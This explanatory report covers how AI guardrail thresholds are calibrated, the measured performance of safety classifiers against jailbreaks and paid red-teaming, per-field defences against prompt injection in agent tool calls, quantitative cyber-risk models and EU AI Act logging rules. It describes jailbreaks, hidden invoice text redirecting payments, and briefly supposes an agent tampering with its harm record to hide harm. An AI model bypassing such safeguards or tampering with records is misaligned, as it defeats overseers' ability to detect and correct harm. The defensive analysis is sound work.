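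Conformal risk control needs at least 999 labelled violations to certify a miss rate of 0.1%, because even a classifier that catches all n violations in the calibration set can only be certified to a miss rate of 1/(n + 1).

Ray shows that a developer can avoid dividing the limit by calibrating on whole tasks. For each labelled task, a program finds the lowest score among the steps that broke a rule. A threshold at or below that score would have caught every violation in the task. The program then picks a threshold that does this for enough of the tasks. A 5% limit requires only 19 labelled tasks. The method assumes that the old tasks are exchangeable with the new ones from beginning to end, which is a strong assumption because an agent may change its plans when the gate blocks something.

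### How many labelled violations a threshold needs

The same arithmetic gives a minimum for any limit on misses.

| Limit on misses | Fewest labelled violations | Fewest if the gate may miss one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 |

With the smallest allowed calibration set, the gate has to catch every violation in the set, so the lowest-scoring violation alone determines the threshold. A single unusual or mislabelled example can then make the gate block most permitted traffic.

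Ray's largest comparison, in which 23 judges scored the 132 AgentDojo instructions from the Llama Guard test, had the same problem. Ray split the instructions in half 500 times, each time using one half to choose a threshold and the other to measure the errors. With a 5% limit on misses, every judge's threshold blocked everything.

That result was inevitable because a 5% limit needs at least 19 violations, and each half contained only 17 or 18 of the test's 35. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything. Ray's appendix confirms that the halves held too few violations. The hand-picked actions described at the start also included too few, so every judge blocked everything at the 5% limit, even one with an AUC of 0.998. These results are due to the size of the test sets and are not evidence that the judges were bad.

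At a 10% limit, the quality of the judge could affect the results, but the gate still had to catch every violation in the half of the data used for calibration. With Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, as the judge, the gate wrongly blocked 78% of permitted instructions (uncertainty range 66% to 90%). It missed only 1% of violations, so it was far stricter than the limit required. At a 20% limit, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the test was too small to rule out a true rate as high as 26.4%.

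The labels may have made things worse. Some of the attackers' goals are violations only because of who asked for them, so they looked harmless to the judges, who saw only the text. Such a goal is likely to get a low score, and at the 10% limit one low score is enough to lower the threshold. Ray considers this a possible explanation that the data can't prove.

The test couldn't rank the judges either. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, but after allowing for the number of comparisons, Ray found none clearly better than Gemma-2-9B. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 270 to 2,000 items, depending on the judge.

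Collecting more violations is slow when they are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 999 harmful requests in real traffic requires reading about ten million. Developers can instead write violations themselves or pay people to attack the system. But the guarantee no longer applies if those examples differ from what real users send.

### How Anthropic sets its classifiers

Anthropic runs classifiers around its Claude models to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the user's request and the model's reply separately. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards,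 and the first version cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It reads the request and the reply together. They set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This rule fixes the number of false blocks but sets no limit on the miss rate.

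To save money, the team then put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block. The cheaper classifier needs a low threshold because the stronger one never sees the attacks it misses, so the team set it to flag the vast majority of attacks in the company's internal test sets. At that setting it sends on about 10% of traffic. That would be too much to refuse, but it is acceptable because flagged exchanges only get another check. The stronger classifier kept its 0.1% limit. Since the cheaper classifier costs about a third as much, the pair costs roughly 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the cost of running the stronger one on everything.

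In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report it as a flag rate on all traffic. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful requests are rare.

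To measure misses, which none of these figures cover, the company pays people to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues count a breach as serious when a single method gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply checked separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
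| Request and reply checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a stronger check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. One breach in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the figure for the oldest system. The questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between tests. No paid attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme, with much effort and automated tools, found methods that worked on most questions.

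Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a much larger "safety margin" than any earlier model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this margin as requests that the cybersecurity classifiers block although they are probably harmless. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. According to Anthropic, the classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and also high-risk work such as penetration testing, which security professionals do legitimately. They should allow benign work such as debugging. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them to be safe.

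Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not publish the size of the increase.

Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that a retrained classifier had reduced biology blocks by about 85%. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the conversation can continue. A false block therefore does less harm than a refusal would, which by the reasoning above justifies a lower threshold.

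Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retrained it and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests. But Anthropic didn't report the miss rate before or after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

The false-positive rate also depends on how a false positive is defined. Anthropic counts one when a classifier blocks something outside its intended scope. Virology and toxicology are within that scope because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, so a vaccine researcher's question that goes to the weaker model counts as a correct block, though the researcher might disagree. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates.

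An outside test of a different model, with different questions, found a rate far higher than 0.05%. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). Nobody has reviewed the test, and Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time. Academic questions may also be much closer to forbidden subjects than most conversations are. A student could reasonably care more about the 36% than about an average over all users.

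### One judge for several kinds of harm

A threshold that works for one kind of harm may be useless for another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, tested two ready-made safety classifiers on the same three sets of examples and found these AUCs:

| | Toxic messages | Requests whose safety depends on context | Requests for harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
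| WildGuard-7B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

An AUC of 0.34 is worse than chance, because the classifier tended to score harmful requests lower than harmless ones. The last set includes phishing and copyright violations, which ShieldGemma's published categories don't cover. No threshold would make it reliable on those requests, however well it handled toxic messages.

Li and colleagues' own classifier compares each text with stored examples, and it reached an AUC of 0.99 on the requests for harmful help. Its stored examples came from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. When they had it pass uncertain cases to WildGuard, as in a two-stage system, the AUC on that set fell to 0.84 because WildGuard performed worse on it. Their paper is a preprint in its second version, which replaced figures from the first that had no traceable records.

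### Separate thresholds for the fields of a tool call

A single action can also combine parts that carry very different risks. When an agent pays an invoice, it fills in named fields such as the account and the amount. Hidden text in the invoice could lead it to enter an attacker's account. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, argue that a limit on the average error across all fields poorly protects the few that matter most. For example, text from a web page may influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient.

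An average limit can hide a high error rate in a rare type of field, just as the clinic's average hid the errors in Tamil. If a type makes up a share p of all fields, an average limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p for that type. In the researchers' tests, recipients, accounts and other targets made up about 12% of fields, so a 1% average limit could allow violations in about 8% of them. To guarantee 1% for targets without distinguishing between types, the gate would have to keep the average below 0.12% and would therefore block far more harmless fields.

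In an extreme case from the tests on InjecAgent, the gate let through every target field that an attacker had changed, even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%, within the average limit of 10%.

Rahman and colleagues give each type of field its own limit and threshold. Their score measures how closely a field resembles the untrusted text, minus how closely it resembles the user's own request. If a field scores too high, the gate restores a trusted value where it has one, and otherwise rejects the call or asks a person. They compared this with other defences on recorded runs of agents built on six language models:

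| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the gate rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores flagged fields | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One limit on the average | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on an earlier system | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| A limit for each type of field | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

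Separate limits stopped every attack, but they also interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields. A company that mostly schedules meetings might prefer the fixed threshold, while one that moves money might not. The runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't respond to a block, and completion rates in live use could be higher or lower. The method checks only the values in the fields, so these thresholds don't help if an attacker persuades the agent to use the wrong tool.

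Dividing fields into types makes the shortage of labelled examples worse. Each model's calibration set had 145 to 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 fields that held passwords or other credentials, and sometimes none. Rahman and colleagues therefore grouped credentials with targets and commands and set a single limit for the group. Because credentials are a small part of the group, the averaging problem returns for them, so the researchers don't claim a separate guarantee for credentials.

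The protection a limit gives also depends on how common attacks are, because the limit counts all fields of a type, including those that no attacker has touched. In the tests, attackers had targeted about 85% to 94% of the runs' target fields. If they targeted only 1 recipient field in 200 in real use, a gate that let every attack through would have a violation rate of at most 0.5% and would meet a 1% limit. A developer can avoid this by calibrating on attacked fields alone, an option Rahman and colleagues also describe. The limit then applies to the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are.

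## Can a tolerable level of safety or cyber risk be written as a parameter?

Anthropic set a classifier to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but that rate doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier prevents. Regulators and the public mostly want to limit the harm itself. A risk is the probability of a harm of a given severity over a given period, such as a 1% chance per year that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause more than $500 million of damage.

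Some industries already set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

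A developer could add the line "maximum annual risk = 1%" to a guardrail's settings, but the guardrail would have no measured risk to compare it with. The transfer cap works because the program stores the day's total, and ε works because the amount of noise added during training is known. The risk of a cyberattack depends on how many criminals there are, how well their victims defend themselves and what other companies' models can do, and the guardrail has no data on any of these. A year without an attack would be only weak evidence that the limit had been met, since even a true risk of 20% per year would leave an 80% chance of such a year.

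### Choosing the limit

Anyone choosing the number must first decide which harms it covers. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall strictness hardly changed, but someone who compared 30 with 100 might think the rules had become much looser.

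The period a limit covers also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' business cycles, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so an annual limit could miss that risk.

Cyberattacks happened long before AI, so a limit would usually apply to the risk AI adds rather than the total. Someone then has to choose the baseline for measuring that added risk. If a company compares its new model with a world in which competitors are about to release similar ones, the added risk looks small. Every company could reason this way and use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

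Other industries offer only rough guidance on what level of risk is tolerable. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, apparently because they copied the figure from one another. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that acceptable probabilities ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

The main argument for setting such limits anyway is that companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, usually without stating how much. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever the tests found is acceptable. It also lets the company compare cyber and biological risks in the same units, so it doesn't spend heavily on one and neglect the other.

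The main argument against setting a numerical risk limit is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, since there are few past incidents to learn from. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, or having regulators check the estimates. They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help choose the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They also recommend against basing a decision on a risk estimate alone.

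### From a risk limit to a threshold

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a risk limit could affect daily operations. It pairs two measurements. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually the model's score on a capability test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The company then writes rules that if the model's score reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level. Fixing any two of the risk limit, the capability level and the safeguard level determines the third. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, development has to stop until they can.

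Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the company must protect it from theft at "security level 3" to keep the chance of $500 million of damage below 1% per year. For a guardrail, the control indicator could be how many conversations per month get past the safeguards. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks in this way remains difficult.

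The whole chain has four steps, each with its own evidence:

| Step | Example | Evidence | Main judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | At most 1% per year | Other industries' limits, public consultation | How much harm is acceptable |
| Capability level | 60% on a hacking test | Studies of attackers with and without AI, or experts' estimates | What a test score means for real attacks |
| Strength of safeguards | Stop 80% of attackers | Paid attempts to get past them | How hard real attackers will try |
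| Runtime threshold | Block at a score of 35 | Labelled violations | Whether future attacks will resemble them |

Uncertainty in experts' risk estimates carries over to how effective the safeguards must be. As an invented example, suppose the limit on added risk is 1 percentage point per year, and experts estimate that a model without safeguards would add 5. If the risk falls in proportion to the number of attackers the model helps, the safeguards must stop 80% of them. They would need to stop 50% if the estimate were 2 points, and 95% if it were 20.

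The 80% is a share of attackers, but a gate filters individual requests, and a blocked attacker can rephrase and try again. If every attacker tries once, a 20% miss rate is low enough. If every attacker tries 50 times and the misses are independent, the miss rate has to be about 0.45%, because 0.9955⁵⁰ is about 0.80. The developer could then use conformal risk control to choose a threshold for that miss rate, which would require at least about 220 labelled violations.

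The gate would apply that threshold exactly, but the threshold depends on the experts' figure of 5 points and on a guess about how often attackers retry. The actual risk could therefore easily be several times the limit even if the software worked correctly.

### A cyber-risk model, step by step

The weakest link in this chain is probably the one between a test score and real harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to supply it with nine models of different attacks. Campos and several of the same colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, took part. Each model multiplies four factors:

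expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

One of the models covers ransomware attacks on firms with about 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers in this model are teams of about ten people who get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, then both lock the data and threaten to publish it. To estimate how many such teams there would be without AI, the researchers narrowed down a larger group:

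| Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|
| Criminal affiliates of eight ransomware operations | 700 |
| About a third are skilled teams of ten | 200 |
| 40% of those attack firms of this size | 80 |
| 40% of those both lock and steal data | 32 |
| 29% of those get in through a software flaw | About 10 |

The 700 is itself an assumption. One operation, LockBit, once had about 190 affiliates, and the researchers assumed 150 for each of the three largest operations and 50 for each of the other five. Their sources also disagreed about how many attackers both lock and steal data, so they used the easiest figure to work with.

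The researchers first estimated the number of attempts from the work each one takes. They assumed that half of all attacks fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which they rounded up to 5. If six of the ten members carry out attacks, the team could make six attempts a week. That seemed too many for such a small group, so they halved it to three, or about 150 a year. Records of past attacks suggested 350, and they settled on 200.

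Ten teams making 200 attempts each would make 2,000 attempts a year. The researchers' ranges run from 1 to 40 teams and from 75 to 500 attempts per team, so the total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the range is still very wide for a baseline that doesn't yet include AI.

The probability of success is also a product, because an attack has to succeed at every step, from getting in to locking the files. To finish the calculation with invented figures, suppose 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000. The expected damage is then 2,000 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $20 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the damage would roughly double to $41 million, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

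Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would change each factor. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The experts estimated each factor for attackers with an AI system able to solve a particular test problem, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of problem difficulty. One expert gave a value a third as high as the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard problems.

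This took so much time that the human experts covered only the model of small-firm ransomware. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the ransomware model, where both methods were used, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts sometimes predicted a rise in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

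The AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, who thought current tools might hinder an attacker and gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Where the baseline had included a small chance of very large values, a narrower range lowered the average. The apparent fall in risk is therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

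Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They hope that publishing numbers will help experts see where they disagree, and the table of ransomware teams serves this purpose well. Someone who thinks that 80% of the teams both lock and steal data can double the result and work out the implications.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so they leave out the effect of a gate, which a guardrail's developer would need to know. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That would be a start, but it wouldn't account for attackers who might turn to another company's model when one company's gate stops them.

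Expected damage also differs from the probability of a disaster. A 1% chance per year of losing $500 million has an expected cost of $5 million a year, the same as a steady loss of $5 million every year. An estimate of expected damage therefore can't show whether a company has met a limit on the chance of a $500 million attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately.

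### How numerical are the laboratories' levels?

AI companies mostly define capability levels without first setting a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model can do, without specifying the likelihood or severity of harm. They also found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that harm was.

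In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework describes that level in words. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The framework quantifies the harm it is meant to prevent: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it gives no acceptable probability of that harm and no time period for measuring it.

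Test scores can inform the decision, but people still have to judge whether the flaws a model found in a test show that it could find flaws in "many" real systems. Software can then use their decision as a switch, for instance to apply stricter classifiers to Astra than to a weaker model. It can enforce the switch exactly, but it can't check whether their judgment was right.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also relies mainly on capabilities. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and can choose to add estimates of risk.

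Regulators already use one number that a program could read, the amount of computation that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose "systemic risk". Training software can count these operations, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the count is a poor guide to harm. They would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely.

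### What it takes to test for a rare failure

Instead of making these estimates, a company could run its system many times and count the harmful outcomes. This works for common failures, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as failures become rarer.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less. For small p, the answer is about 3/p:

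| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

If each trial is an agent's task that takes ten minutes, three million trials take 57 years of computing time, or three weeks on 1,000 machines. A large company could do that, but it must also recognise the failures. If its judge detects only half of them, it needs about six million trials. And a rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because a service that handles 100 million requests daily would still fail about 100 times a day.

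The requirement that tests be independent is a bigger problem than their cost. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that electronic parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how long they last on average. Software failures, by contrast, are systematic, which means that a design flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Running one harmless request three million times would therefore reveal little about a different request that triggers the flaw.

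Like the guarantee for a calibrated threshold, the result doesn't apply to attackers. Someone who finds one message that makes the system fail can send it again and share it with others. The failure rate for that message could be 100%, even if the test correctly showed a rate below one in a million for ordinary users.

Aviation has the same difficulty, because showing a failure rate below one in a billion per flight-hour by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. The industry instead analyses how failures of separate parts could combine into an accident. Khlaaf doubts that this approach would work for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. When Khlaaf wrote in 2023, many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software had no developed equivalent for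 machine-learning models.

### Estimating harm before each action

A guardrail could estimate the danger of each action as it comes up, instead of testing every situation in advance. This idea belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines the family by three components: a world model that predicts what the system's actions will do, a safety specification that states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

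*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for a verifier of this kind. The verifier calculates a cautious estimate of the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and a gate blocks the action if the estimate is above a chosen threshold. That threshold would be the closest thing to a risk limit that a program could read.

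The program starts with a set of theories about how the world works and a probability for each. As data come in, it raises the probability of theories that predicted them well and lowers the others, following Bayes' rule. Suppose it has reached these values and the agent now proposes an action:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
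| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 4% |
| D | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.98%, so a gate with a 1% limit would allow the action. But if C is true, the chance of harm is 4%. The cautious method goes down the list and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those above it. With α at 5%, it keeps C, which has 9 of 99 points, and drops D, which has 1 of 100. It then takes the highest chance of harm among the theories it kept, 4%, so the gate blocks the action. With α at 0.5%, it would also keep D, and the estimate would rise to 50%.

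Let p be the probability the program gave the true theory, whichever it is, before seeing any data, and let δ be the chance of failure that people are willing to accept. Because the data come from the true theory, they seldom count heavily against it, and the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ × p, the program keeps the true theory at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the real chance of harm is never above the estimate. The guarantee holds even if conditions change over time, provided the true theory covers the change.

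Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple game. In each round, an agent picked one of ten options and received a reward. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. The program started with 1,024 possible theories of how the rewards worked, all equally likely. For a 5% chance of failure, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With middling values, the guardrail performed about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, but those values were too large to give a useful guarantee.

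Risk also builds up over many actions, as a gate's misses do. Even with a guardrail that knew the true theory, the agent often blew up when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that limit can add up to a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the chance below 1% for the whole game would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

Outside a game, the argument's premises are hard to meet. One is that the set of theories includes the true one. For an assistant that sends emails and moves money, a complete theory would have to predict people, companies and other software. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the safety specification, and should overestimate danger where it simplifies. The shield that assumes the road is always wet does this. Bengio and colleagues add that, when the data are independent draws from one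 source, the program will settle on the theories closest to the truth even if none is exactly right. This is only limited reassurance, because a theory can fit ordinary data very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

The other main objection concerns harm, which the method treats as a yes-or-no event to which each theory gives a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave the data about harm to future work. If people state the rule in ordinary language, the program could keep several interpretations and give each a probability, so that an ambiguous rule makes the gate more cautious. This seems better than committing to one interpretation, but people would still have to make sure that the interpretations include the one they meant, and they may not agree on which one that is.

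An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the data fit the theories "harm happened" and "the system recorded harm" equally well. An agent guided by the second theory would have no reason to avoid harm it could hide. Bengio and colleagues reply that, with a small enough α, the program would probably keep both theories until the record first failed. If the true theory counts tampering as a harm, the gate could therefore block the first attempt.

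The calculation may be too slow. The game had 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one, but a realistic set would be far too large for that. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the probabilities with neural networks, which can make mistakes. The agent might learn to find actions whose danger the networks underestimate, just as an attacker can look for text that fools a judge. A later version of the paper, which cites work from 2025, still lists this among six open problems, along with how to keep the gate from blocking too much.

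### Limiting the conditions of use

A developer who can't put a number on the risk can still restrict the conditions in which the system operates. Engineers who work on self-driving cars call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. A car might be approved for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets or snow.

Khlaaf proposes the same approach for AI systems in general. A general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk as a whole. Khlaaf observes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Developers would likewise assess each intended use of a model separately. They would describe the application, the people involved, how data enter and leave the system, the groups it might treat unfairly and the assets at stake, and then look for hazards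 under those conditions.

For the email assistant, the domain might be a list like this:

- The user is an employee who has logged in.
- Recipients have addresses at the same company.
- The assistant can read the calendar but not the personnel files.
- Transfers go only to suppliers already on the books, up to $500 a day for each.
- Messages concern orders and deliveries.

A program can exactly enforce every condition except the last, which needs a judge. The developer could instead have the assistant fill in fixed templates for orders and deliveries, which a program can check, but this would make the assistant less useful.

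Restricting the domain also makes testing more informative. A company can collect real messages about orders and deliveries and test the system on them, whereas nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of everything people might ask a general chatbot. If employees choose from 40 templates and 200 suppliers, the company can test all 8,000 combinations.

The assistant could meet the conditions and still behave badly, for example by ordering 10,000 boxes of paper instead of 10. Restrictions on one company's product also do little to stop someone who steals the underlying model or uses a different one for an attack, so they can't replace an estimate of society-wide cyber risk. Such restrictions suit a business that knows what it wants an assistant to do.

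## What does the law require to be set and logged, and what can a log show?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test certain AI systems against numerical limits, which the companies choose themselves, and to keep records of how those systems run. Outsiders who want to check the choice of limits have to rely largely on logs, which show what a guardrail blocked much better than what it missed.

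### Numbers chosen by the provider

The duties on testing, accuracy and logs apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An assistant that sends email and pays invoices probably belongs to neither group, though its developer could still use the Act as a guide. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

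Article 9 covers risk management. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. A threshold here is a pass mark for a test, whereas a gate's threshold is the score at which it blocks.

Suppose a provider writes down in advance that its gate may miss at most 5% of unauthorised payments, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. The gate passes if it catches all of 59 independent test violations, because a gate with a 5% miss rate would catch them all less than 5% of the time. With only 20 test violations, even a gate that caught them all would fail. Article 9 would also allow a limit of 1% or 20% if the provider could show that it suited the purpose. But the provider must set the limit before the test,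 so it can't find a miss rate of 12% and then choose a limit of 15%.

The same article requires the remaining risk to be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but it gives no probability. It ranks the measures a provider should take. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and train users. Safety engineers use much the same order, in which a runtime guardrail comes after a safer design.

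The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The Commission's page on *Recital 74*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, ties the level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Two honest providers could still declare very different figures for the same system if, for example, one counted errors per question and the other per answer.

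In most cases the provider also checks its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses for which the Act can require an outside assessor. A company that sells hiring software can therefore choose the metric, set the pass mark, run the test and assess the result itself, although a national authority may challenge it later. There is a reasonable case for letting providers set their own limits, since no single error rate would suit both a hiring tool and a medical scanner, but it also allows a provider to choose a lenient limit.

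None of these articles requires a gate that enforces the number while the system runs. The Omnibus comes closer in its new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material. The Omnibus lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The Omnibus doesn't specify a miss rate, so providers have to work out what "sufficiently" means.

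### The records the Act asks for

High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The log must help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. For most systems, the article doesn't list what each entry should contain, so a provider could leave out the judge's score and still argue that its log met these aims.

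Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a police database. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not have to include images that produced no match, so if the software fails to recognise a wanted person, the log may contain nothing that would reveal the mistake.

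Article 19 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, especially data protection law. Six months may be too short for some harms. If a supplier's annual audit uncovers a fraudulent payment after nine months, the company may already have deleted the log entry that explained it.

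Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The article sets no number of incidents that triggers this duty, so a deployer that wants a clear threshold has to set its own.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. It moved the dates as follows:

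| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

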